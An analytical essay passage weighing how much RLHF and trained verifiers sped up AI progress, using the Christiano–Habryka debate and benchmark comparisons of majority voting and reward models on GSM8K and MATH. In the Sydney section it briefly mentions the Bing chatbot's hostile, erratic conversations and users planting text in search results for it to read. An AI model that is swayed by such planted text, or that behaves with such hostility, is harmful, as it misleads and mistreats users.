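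Periods when scientists could not communicate give a rough check on whether others would have made the same discoveries. Clancy describes research showing that citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% during the First World War. The two sides' research topics drifted apart, the opposite of what one would expect if everyone were bound to make the same discoveries. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians improved, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy also reports that renewed contact did not obviously transform the quality of mathematics, perhaps because each side had found the most important results for itself.

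These rates are hard to apply to AI. Protein structures have one right answer and most scientists use the same method to find it, so duplicates are easy to recognise. AI researchers can get a similar gain in several ways. The two fields also differ in how early they share results. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. AI researchers commonly post papers online as soon as they finish them, so a slower group has less time to complete the same work without knowing it has been done. Even if the two fields had equally many rivals, AI would produce fewer clear cases of groups independently completing the same work.

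### Reading the gap between two dates

The time between the first and second publications of a method can be a misleading estimate of the first group's lead. In one of the races Hill and Stein studied, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University both worked out the structure of the same protein complex. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June 2013 and Leiden's on 21 August. But the teams had deposited their finished structures only one week apart, and Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine did. Most of the two-month gap came from the publication process. The dates on which the groups finished are a better guide to the lead, when they are known.

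Once the first result is public, rivals' later behaviour no longer shows what they would have done without it, because some of them give up. In a study that Clancy reviews, the number of later patent applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15% when the American patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. Those inventors apparently found out in time and did something else. So if nobody publishes a second verifier after the first one appears, that is not good evidence that the first had a long lead.

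Other rivals continue after a competitor publishes, but the publication gives them a reason to change their project and some help with it. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not finished when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams whose rivals published after the deposit. They put more structures into the paper and wrote more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar, already solved structure, and the winner had just published one.

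The gap can therefore be too long or too short. Suppose group A finishes a verifier in December and publishes it in January, and group B publishes its own in July.

- If B had finished in February, after months of work and without hearing of A's result, then A's lead over B was about two months.
- If B only started in January because it had read A's paper, the gap measures how long it takes to copy A. Without the paper, B might have started years later, or never.
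- If B was nearly finished in January and then spent five months adding experiments to distinguish its paper from A's, the true lead was much shorter than the gap.

Only the first case gives a usable figure, and establishing it requires evidence that B's work came too early to have depended on A's. A submission deadline, a dated draft or a code repository might provide that evidence. A statement that the work was concurrent is weaker evidence, especially when people move between laboratories or hear about results before publication.

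Even then, two months is an upper limit on how much A's work brought the date forward. A third group might have been only a month behind and have dropped its project in January without telling anyone. On the other hand, B may have hurried because it suspected competition, and might have taken a little longer without A. Teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

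The limit also applies only to removing A, not to removing all safety-motivated research. It is evidence about replaceability and doesn't show how large the discovery's effect was.

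## RLHF and its estimated speed-up in days and weeks

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both knew the field well, argued publicly about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Habryka, who runs the forum, disputed it in the comments. Christiano later guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought it forward by at least a month or two through ChatGPT alone. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and how much the money that followed ChatGPT accelerated AI.

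### From a research project to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. By his account, most machine learning researchers he had talked to before then, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI systems on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered having a program stand in for the human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. In the 2017 paper that followed, simulated robots and Atari-playing agents learned surprisingly well from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

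Christiano wanted to do the same with language models. Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. The team improved the method in a follow-up paper on summarising text, until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into products, which resulted in InstructGPT, the family of models Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. Christiano had left OpenAI by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the following February, as *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* recounts.

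By the time of InstructGPT, outsiders could see that RLHF was useful for more than alignment. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's post on an MIT Media Lab site, recommended RLHF even to people who cared only about capabilities, because the small version of InstructGPT had matched the full-sized GPT-3. From then on, any laboratory had a reason to copy OpenAI. It is much less clear whether any would have developed RLHF without OpenAI's papers.

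### Who else would have built it

As a base rate, Christiano expects safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to make AI more capable. Research also has diminishing returns, so removing a few people from a field slows it by less than their share of the work.

Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose safety researchers are 2% of the field and each contributes a quarter as much to capabilities as other researchers do. Removing them would cut capabilities effort by about 0.5%. If progress grows with the square root of effort, it would slow by about 0.25%, or less than four days over four years.

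That is a sensible starting point for a safety paper picked at random, but an average is weak evidence about RLHF, which people argue about because it turned out to be unusually useful. One commenter also objected that most machine learning researchers are not trying to build powerful general AI either, so comparing headcounts understates what safety researchers contribute to it. Christiano agreed that the details of a particular case could overturn his expectation, but he thought most critics were not engaging with those details realistically. Habryka replied that he had been engaging with them for two years, by arguing that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models.

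Habryka said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022, but Irving had joined DeepMind by then and co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow isn't independent evidence either. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* mentions a better candidate, its author's former labmates, who were working with "a similar RLHF setup". An academic group like that may have had the idea, but it probably lacked a model as strong as GPT-3 to use it on.

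Christiano's own candidate was John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought that the success of GPT-3 would have drawn Schulman to language models anyway, where he would have done RLHF "or something else equally good". Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and would have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was speeding up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Part of this disagreement is about whom to remove in the counterfactual, since Schulman can replace Christiano's team only if we don't remove everyone who was motivated by safety.

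The lack of imitators seems to me a more serious problem for Christiano than the lack of rivals. OpenAI had published the basic method in 2017 and applied it to language models in 2019. A laboratory that had no interest in RLHF when it could read how to do it was unlikely to invent it during the same years. Habryka recalled, while warning that he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once found this lack of interest reassuring, because more people who cared about capabilities would have been working on RLHF if it were commercially important. After ChatGPT, it looks at least as likely that those people had overlooked its value.

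Christiano's reply holds even if no rival was working on RLHF before 2022. He wrote that OpenAI did the work before it mattered much commercially, and that somebody would have done it later, when it did. If that is right, OpenAI could have been several years ahead, but mostly before language models were good enough for anyone to profit from RLHF. A rival who started when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 could have taken two years and still finished before ChatGPT. Christiano also said that he had talked to many people at OpenAI before he started on RLHF, and that it was never plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models. He thought that if people had done without RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

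### How much RLHF added to ChatGPT

Christiano thought cruder methods worked nearly as well. He expected that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. He thought ChatGPT also succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users instead of offering it only to developers, because it was easy to try, and because most people had not noticed how much language models had already improved. Habryka had attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the version behind ChatGPT.

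Two OpenAI models built from GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, allow a rough comparison of supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. OpenAI fine-tuned the first on outputs that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for the second, which it released within about a week of ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter in *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, tested both models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and found the newer one "a bit better". Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed with each other. One who had worked with the models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in several small Turing tests and ChatGPT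 much better at dialogue from the first day.

This comparison probably understates what human feedback contributed, because text-davinci-002 also learned from outputs that people had rated. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether to call this reinforcement learning, and one asked whether some of the rated outputs had come from InstructGPT models that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. If so, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating models trained with RLHF, and a world without RLHF would have had a worse substitute. But OpenAI may also have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways, in which case the comparison overstates RLHF's contribution.

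RLHF could also matter more for avoiding bad answers than for producing good ones. Habryka argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been keeping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over this. Christiano thought the biggest problem had been that the models were much weaker. A third commenter guessed that the two training methods differed only modestly at producing good responses but more at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad responses. Average scores on a test such as TriviaQA would not reflect most of that difference.

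Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to be a test of what companies would have had without RLHF. It became notorious for hostile and erratic conversations soon after its launch. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it by supervised learning, without RLHF. Habryka concluded that if the guess was right, the next-best method produced an "economically unviable" product while RLHF produced a viable one. On that view, the modest difference in test scores corresponded to a large difference in commercial value.

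Another commenter thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Good supervised fine-tuning could evidently produce a better model than Sydney. Habryka found this explanation plausible but was sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still make much worse errors than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

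Sydney is weak evidence for several other reasons. The claim about its training was a guess. Sydney could also read search results, and some users were planting text for it to find. Microsoft launched it about ten weeks after ChatGPT, when every large technology company was under pressure to respond. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft might have waited until the chatbot behaved better. If supervised fine-tuning could have produced an acceptable chatbot after a few more months of work, RLHF made one available a few months sooner, even if Habryka was right about everything else.

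### A few days, from a few tenths of a percent

Christiano estimated his own effect in a footnote he added long after publishing the post, because readers had interpreted his position in very different ways. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language model training from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called the first two of these figures wild guesses.

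The arithmetic is right. Four years contain 1,461 days, so making progress 0.3% faster over that period gains 4.4 days. A 0.2% speed-up gains about three days, and a 0.5% speed-up gains about a week. The ranking is also plausible. If Christiano was 50th and accelerated AI by 0.3%, and everyone above him did at least as much, then the top 50 together accelerated it by at least 15%, which is believable for what was then a fairly small field.

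But Christiano estimated only his own effect, so people are wrong to quote his figure as the speed-up from RLHF. It leaves out what Irving, Lowe and their teams did, and it includes some work on language models that was not RLHF. If ten people had each brought powerful AI forward by 4.4 days, and their effects simply added up, the total would be about six weeks. Effects on a shared project rarely add up that simply, but a few days for Christiano is still compatible with several weeks for RLHF.

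It also assumes that the days gained were permanent. If other researchers would have matched the early work by 2023, its direct contribution to the AI systems of later years would have shrunk towards zero. Any lasting effect would have to be indirect, most likely through investment.

### ChatGPT and the money that followed

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. He thought that if you assigned credit the way Habryka did, the effects of GPT-3, GPT-4, OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else would add up to far more than the variation in AI investment they were supposed to explain.

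Habryka tried to show that his figure was consistent with total investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year and attributed half of this variation to the success or failure of particular products. On these assumptions, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount.

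Christiano himself then corrected the mathematics behind his objection, in defence of Habryka's estimate. Variances add up to 100%, but effects do not. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far investment typically strays from its average. If the standard deviation is $100 billion, then 100 independent causes could each move investment by $10 billion, because

100 × 10² = 100².

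The sizes of these effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, but some causes raise investment and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. If we redo Habryka's calculation with his 50% as a standard deviation, an effect of $10 billion accounts for only 0.3% to 2% of the variance due to products. His claim was therefore easier to believe than his own defence of it suggested. However, the correction assumes that the causes are independent. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3.5 and on OpenAI's existence, so adding up their separate effects would still count some money more than once.

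Much of the dispute about the $10 billion was a misunderstanding about what counted as investment. When Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining it, he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2–5%, which is $10 billion out of a total of $500 billion or $200 billion. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only one year, he expected less than a week. Including other effects, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

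These figures imply strongly diminishing returns. A 5% increase in investment for a year pays for 2.6 extra weeks of work at the old rate of spending. If the increase moves progress forward by less than one week, each extra 1% of investment speeds up progress by less than 0.4%. At that rate, a 5% increase would have to last about two years to gain the two weeks at the top of Christiano's range.

The total might also be too high. One commenter calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 workers, at $300,000 in salary and twice as much in equipment per worker, when the companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. He guessed that the major companies were investing about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups and other new organisations gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7%. At Christiano's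 rate of conversion, the speed-up would be about three weeks instead of one or two.

**Habryka's multiplier.** Habryka still expected a much larger effect, of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought a good part of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as harmful as an average dollar of AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. The midpoint of his range is 12 weeks, almost five times Christiano's midpoint of two and a half weeks. The multiplier alone could account for most of that gap.

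The multiplier of three to five assumes that a dollar spent on AGI research brings AGI forward ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications, which Habryka described as a random guess with huge uncertainty. If the guess is right and 5% of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research, an average dollar is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 dollars spent on applications. For ChatGPT's money to be three to five times as effective, between 37% and 69% of it would have to go to AGI research. If 20% of ordinary investment already goes there, an average dollar is worth 2.8, and a multiplier of five is impossible, because even money spent entirely on AGI research would be only 3.6 times as effective. The multiplier therefore requires that very little of the money already in AI was going towards AGI and that much of the new money was.

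**RLHF's share.** The estimates so far are for the speed-up from ChatGPT's release as a whole, and RLHF is responsible for only part of it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano gave no percentage, but his view that supervised fine-tuning would have had a very similar effect suggests that RLHF's share was small. The table uses 10% to illustrate his position.

| Effect of ChatGPT's release | RLHF's share | Speed-up from RLHF |
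|---|---|---|
| 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | 10% (illustrative) | 1–3 days |
| 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | 50% (Habryka) | ½–2 weeks |
| 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | 10% (illustrative) | 6–11 days |
| 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | 50% (Habryka) | 4–8 weeks |

With these numbers, the two disagreements matter about equally. Each changes the estimate by a factor of about five, and together they raise it from two days to six weeks. Evidence about Sydney or text-davinci-002 can only help settle the disagreement about RLHF's share. Settling the other requires knowing where investors' money went and how much it accelerated research.

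Habryka's range could be higher still. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. If the same adjustment applies to the 8 to 16 weeks, the total becomes 12 to 24 weeks and RLHF's half of it becomes 6 to 12.

The figures in the table are probably also too high because they treat the share of ChatGPT's success that depended on RLHF as if it would never have happened otherwise. Christiano argued that it makes more sense to ask how much investment moved forward in time, and by how long. He expected the public to eventually discover how good language models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the extra investment would have arrived three and a half months later without RLHF, the loss is about 30% of one year's increase. Christiano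 valued a full year's increase at less than a week, so 30% of it would be about two days at most. With Habryka's multiplier, it could reach about ten days.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI could have made GPT-4 into a popular product without RLHF, which is the point in dispute over Sydney. If a good substitute would have taken two years to develop, the delay would have been much longer and the figures in the table would be more accurate.

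### Training language models at all

Christiano's concession during the exchange may matter more than any of these estimates. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their involvement in training language models, and that RLHF was a lesser concern. RLHF makes an existing model more useful, but a bigger model can do things that no amount of feedback would get from a small one.

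There is good evidence that OpenAI's decision to build bigger models was partly a safety project. Amodei, who left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, later said in a discussion with his co-founders that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that a safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI did the scaling work, partly because its members wanted to forecast AI trends and be taken seriously, and Amodei agreed.

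If Amodei is right, then without RLHF, OpenAI might have lacked one of its reasons for building GPT-3 when it did. None of the estimates above includes this possible effect. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own part in early language model training but not Amodei's, and the calculations about ChatGPT assume that GPT-3.5 already existed.

Safety researchers developed only part of the approach. When a commenter claimed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy, Christiano corrected him. Mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT uses. At OpenAI, Radford introduced the method of training it on large amounts of text, for reasons unrelated to alignment. His first results gave anyone who wanted more capable models a reason to try a bigger one. Google had the computers and staff to do so, although it initially chose not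 to scale up aggressively.

It is much harder to guess how long others would have waited to bet on scaling than how long they would have waited to develop RLHF. One forum commenter, who said he was just eyeballing it, thought that ChatGPT-like capabilities would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had not made that bet. I would not put much weight on this figure, but it shows how the scaling decision could outweigh everything else. If there was only a 5% chance that the bet depended on safety researchers' motives, the expected lead would still be 8 to 18 weeks (5% of three to seven years), which is longer than Habryka's 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF. A lead in reaching ChatGPT-like capabilities need not bring AGI forward by as much, since companies that started later could have scaled up more quickly.

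### What later substitutes show

By 2026 developers had several alternatives to the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Each of them replaces a different part of it.

**Direct preference optimisation.** Researchers at Stanford introduced this method in 2023. It uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. RLHF looks for a language model π that earns a high reward r without straying far from its starting point π₀, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty for straying. The best possible π for this goal makes an answer y to a problem x more or less probable according to its reward:

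π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β).

Solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x.

That last term cancels out when we compare two answers to the same problem. If people's choices depend on the difference in reward in the way that RLHF's reward models usually assume, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)].

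So the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model. In the kennel problem, suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the solution that gives 147 and halved the probability of the one that gives 49. Then d is log 4, and the formula predicts that a contractor will prefer the 147 solution 80% of the time. Training adjusts the language model until such predictions match the contractors' choices.

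Direct preference optimisation shows that developers can often do without RLHF's more complicated procedure. But its inventors started from a goal RLHF researchers had already written down, and they could compare their results with RLHF's. The method is therefore poor evidence that somebody would have trained language models on human comparisons by 2023 if OpenAI had not done so first.

With **AI feedback**, a language model compares the answers, and people only write the principles or instructions it follows. Anthropic published such a method in December 2022. While developing RLHF, Christiano and his colleagues had already discussed the possibility that later models might predict human judgements so well that nobody would need to collect new ones. AI feedback therefore makes human labels replaceable once good enough models exist. However, developers have often used models trained with RLHF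 as the judges, so the quality of AI feedback today does not show how well it would have worked without RLHF.

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that reinforcement learning with such rewards could produce strong mathematical reasoning without human preference data. This is the best evidence that reasoning ability did not depend on RLHF. It is less informative about ChatGPT, since no program can check whether a reply to an upset customer is tactful. DeepSeek went back to preference-based reward models to make its reasoning model helpful in general conversation.

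The reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF also came from outside alignment research. Schulman and his colleagues published it in 2017 as a general-purpose method, and DeepSeek used a variant of it. Without any work on RLHF, researchers could still have used the algorithm to train language models on checkable answers, but they would have lacked OpenAI's experience of making it work on large language models.

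These substitutes make it unlikely that RLHF is still a bottleneck for the most capable systems. If RLHF had never existed, developers in 2026 would probably get most of its benefits another way. That supports Christiano's view that RLHF did little to speed up the more distant capabilities, apart from any lasting effect of the investment it attracted. It doesn't settle his dispute with Habryka about 2022, because a substitute that works in 2026 may need stronger models than anyone had then.

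The dates of these substitutes don't show how long the field would have gone without RLHF either. Without RLHF, developers would have had more reason to look for an alternative, so they might have found one sooner. They might also have found one later, because they wouldn't have seen from OpenAI's success that training on preferences was worth the trouble. Even the best supervised fine-tuning of recent years is doubtful evidence of what developers could have done without RLHF. In 2023 a group at Stanford made Alpaca, a capable small chatbot, by supervised fine-tuning alone, and many others copied the approach. But Alpaca's training examples came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

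## What trained verifiers add over cheaper methods

Verifiers are easier to compare with their substitutes than RLHF is, because several teams have tested both on the same model and the same problems. The most important substitute is majority voting (also called self-consistency), in which a model answers a question many times and the system returns the most frequent answer. Voting only requires generating answers and counting them, so researchers would have had it even if nobody had trained a verifier. A verifier's counterfactual value is therefore what it adds over voting. Cobbe and colleagues' well-known comparison with a 30-fold increase in model size instead measures what a verifier adds over a single answer.

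### A hundred attempts against one

Cobbe and colleagues split GSM8K into about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. For the baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the worked solutions and sampled one solution per test problem from each model. In the verifier system, a generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier chose one. They stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes through the training problems because more training made its solutions too similar, and the verifier can choose a correct solution only if the generator has written one.

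With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than the fine-tuned model with 175 billion, which is where the 30-fold figure comes from. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the larger model solved 35% of the test problems after fine-tuning alone and 55% with a verifier. The verifier did not help with few training problems, because it memorised correct answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. Cobbe's team also found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

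The two sides of this comparison used different amounts of test-time compute. If reading a solution takes about as much compute as writing one, then writing and scoring 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much as writing one with the 175-billion-parameter model. That can still be worthwhile, because the small models take far less compute to train. But some of the 30-fold gain came from having 100 attempts, and a vote among those attempts would have achieved part of it.

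Cobbe and colleagues added voting to the verifier by choosing the final answer through a vote among the solutions it ranked highest. With 100 solutions, voting worked best among only the top three to five, and with 3,200 solutions, among about the top 30.

### What a vote can and cannot do

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to the kennel problem. Twenty give the correct answer, 147. Fifteen give 49, twelve give 56, and the rest are scattered over many other numbers. Although 80% of the solutions are wrong, the vote returns 147. Voting works when correct solutions agree more than wrong ones do, which is common in arithmetic because different mistakes often lead to different answers.

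Suppose instead that 25 of the solutions make the same mistake and give 49. The vote returns 49, and generating more solutions will only make that result more certain. A good verifier could still pick one of the 20 correct solutions. So a verifier is most useful on problems where the model sometimes gives the right answer but more often gives the same wrong one.

Wang and colleagues at Google tested voting on four families of language models, without fine-tuning them. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, had the model write 40 solutions to each problem, and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 trained on program code, from 60.1% to 78.0%. They also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution. This did no better than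 counting votes equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. A model's own probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for a trained verifier.

These scores are far above the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues' verifier reached, but they came from better models, so they don't show that voting beats a verifier. Voting did badly on weak models. It raised the score of code-davinci-001, an earlier GPT-3 model, from 14.6% to only 23.4%.

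The scores do show that there were easier ways to match a verifier than the 30-fold figure suggests. Wang and colleagues list code-davinci-002 at 175 billion parameters, the same size as Cobbe's larger model, and it solved more problems with one answer than Cobbe's system did with 100 answers and a verifier. Cobbe's team had also estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters, 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. A model the size of GPT-3 reached 78% with better training data, a prompt with worked examples and a vote among its answers. Comparing a new method with a bigger version of an old model can greatly exaggerate how hard the method is to replace, because developers also improve models in other ways.

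### Outcome labels and step labels on school arithmetic

The fairest early comparison comes from DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which tested voting and verifiers on the same GSM8K problems with the same 70-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem.

They trained an outcome reward model much as Cobbe's team had. To train a process reward model, they asked people to mark the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

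They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the system gets wrong. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one bad step. People judged the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems for each system. The table gives the results for a model they had fine-tuned on worked solutions.

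| How the system chose its answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 41.1% | not given |
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome reward model gave an improvement of 26.3 percentage points over a single solution. A vote achieves 18.8 of those points without a verifier, so the verifier adds 7.5. Even this slightly overstates its contribution, because the verifier system was partly a vote. It added up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that reached the same answer, then chose the answer with the largest total. Taking the single highest-scoring solution instead was about one point worse.

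Voting achieved a smaller share of the improvement, about half, for a version of the model that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt. The verifier added 13.6 points there. If voting would have achieved 50% to 70% of the improvement for Cobbe's larger model, that verifier added 6 to 10 points over voting, compared with 20 points over a single answer.

The verifier's margin over voting shrank as the model improved, from 13.6 points for the model given five examples to 7.5 after fine-tuning and 5.1 after reinforcement learning. But in all three cases, the verifier removed roughly 30% of the mistakes that voting had left. This implies that a verifier adds few points once voting already gets most answers right.

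The verifier made a bigger difference to the reasoning. Voting produced a correct answer with no bad step on about 69% of problems, compared with about 81% for the outcome reward model. This makes sense, because voting uses only final answers, so it can't pick out the solution with sound reasoning when several reach the same answer. The estimates of reasoning error are rough, however. For voting, the error rate would be 4.8% if a solution counted as faulty only when both raters said so, and 18.0% if one rater was enough.

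Step labels barely improved on outcome labels here. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model had in effect learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, and only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They suspected that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to check the final answer by working it out. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps are less likely to spoil the result. The comparison was also a limited test of step labels, because they had few of them and started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's parameters.

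### Step labels on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues tested step labels under conditions much more likely to show a benefit. They used a stronger model, GPT-4 before any RLHF, and the MATH dataset, whose competition problems are far harder than GSM8K's. They moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing. Their 800,000 step labels covered 75,000 solutions.

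Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one low probability makes the whole score low. In the kennel problem, steps scoring 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give the solution a score of 0.84. If the middle step scored 0.10 instead, the solution would score 0.09.

They then had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and compared three ways of choosing among them. They repeated the comparison, with 100 solutions per problem, on recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

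| Method | MATH | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

Voting, which uses no trained verifier, scored 69.6% on MATH. The outcome reward model beat it by 2.8 points, and the process reward model, which was trained on step labels, beat it by 8.6. All three methods chose from the same solutions, so these margins measure what the trained verifiers added with the same generator and test-time compute.

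The outcome reward model's 2.8-point advantage over voting on 500 problems amounts to only 14 problems. With a test of that size, the choice of problems alone could easily shift each score by two points, so the model may have had little or no real advantage. It also did worse than voting on all three Advanced Placement exams, in calculus, chemistry and physics. On calculus it scored 68.9% against 80.0% for voting. It came out ahead overall on the recent exams only because of the AMC contest problems, where voting scored just 32.8%.

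The process reward model's advantage is more convincing. It beat voting on every exam, making 28% fewer mistakes on MATH and 30% fewer on the recent exams, close to what Uesato's verifiers achieved on easier problems. Its lead also grew as the number of solutions increased. Lightman and colleagues saw it regularly pick correct solutions to problems the generator solved only a few percent of the time, which voting would almost never do.

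Step labels may not explain the whole gap between the two verifiers, because Lightman and colleagues trained the two on different solutions. They also trained small verifiers on identical solutions, varying only the kind of label, which the large process reward model supplied. Verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The difference was small when there was little data, which may be why Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference.

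"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the same approach to test active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to label. Labelling a solution with an obvious mistake teaches a verifier very little, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that an existing verifier had rated highly. The verifier must have been mistaken about at least one step in each of these. Selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. If the same factor applied to the full project, random selection would have needed about two million labels to match the 800,000 they collected, and a competitor without this technique would have paid much more for labels. However, the estimate comes from small models, and the researchers' attempts to keep updating the verifier that selected the solutions were unstable.

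### Reasoning models and the answer key

Verifiers can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which might have mattered more for later systems. Reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length before answering, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. If that training had required a trained model to judge answers, verifiers would have been close to a bottleneck.

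A learned reward model did seem to help in a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues. They trained their fine-tuned model further by rewarding correct final answers, which reduced its error with a single solution from 41.1% to 35.0%. Rewarding high scores from the outcome reward model instead reduced the error to 31.2%. They thought the learned reward worked better because it favoured solutions that reached the right answer through correct reasoning.

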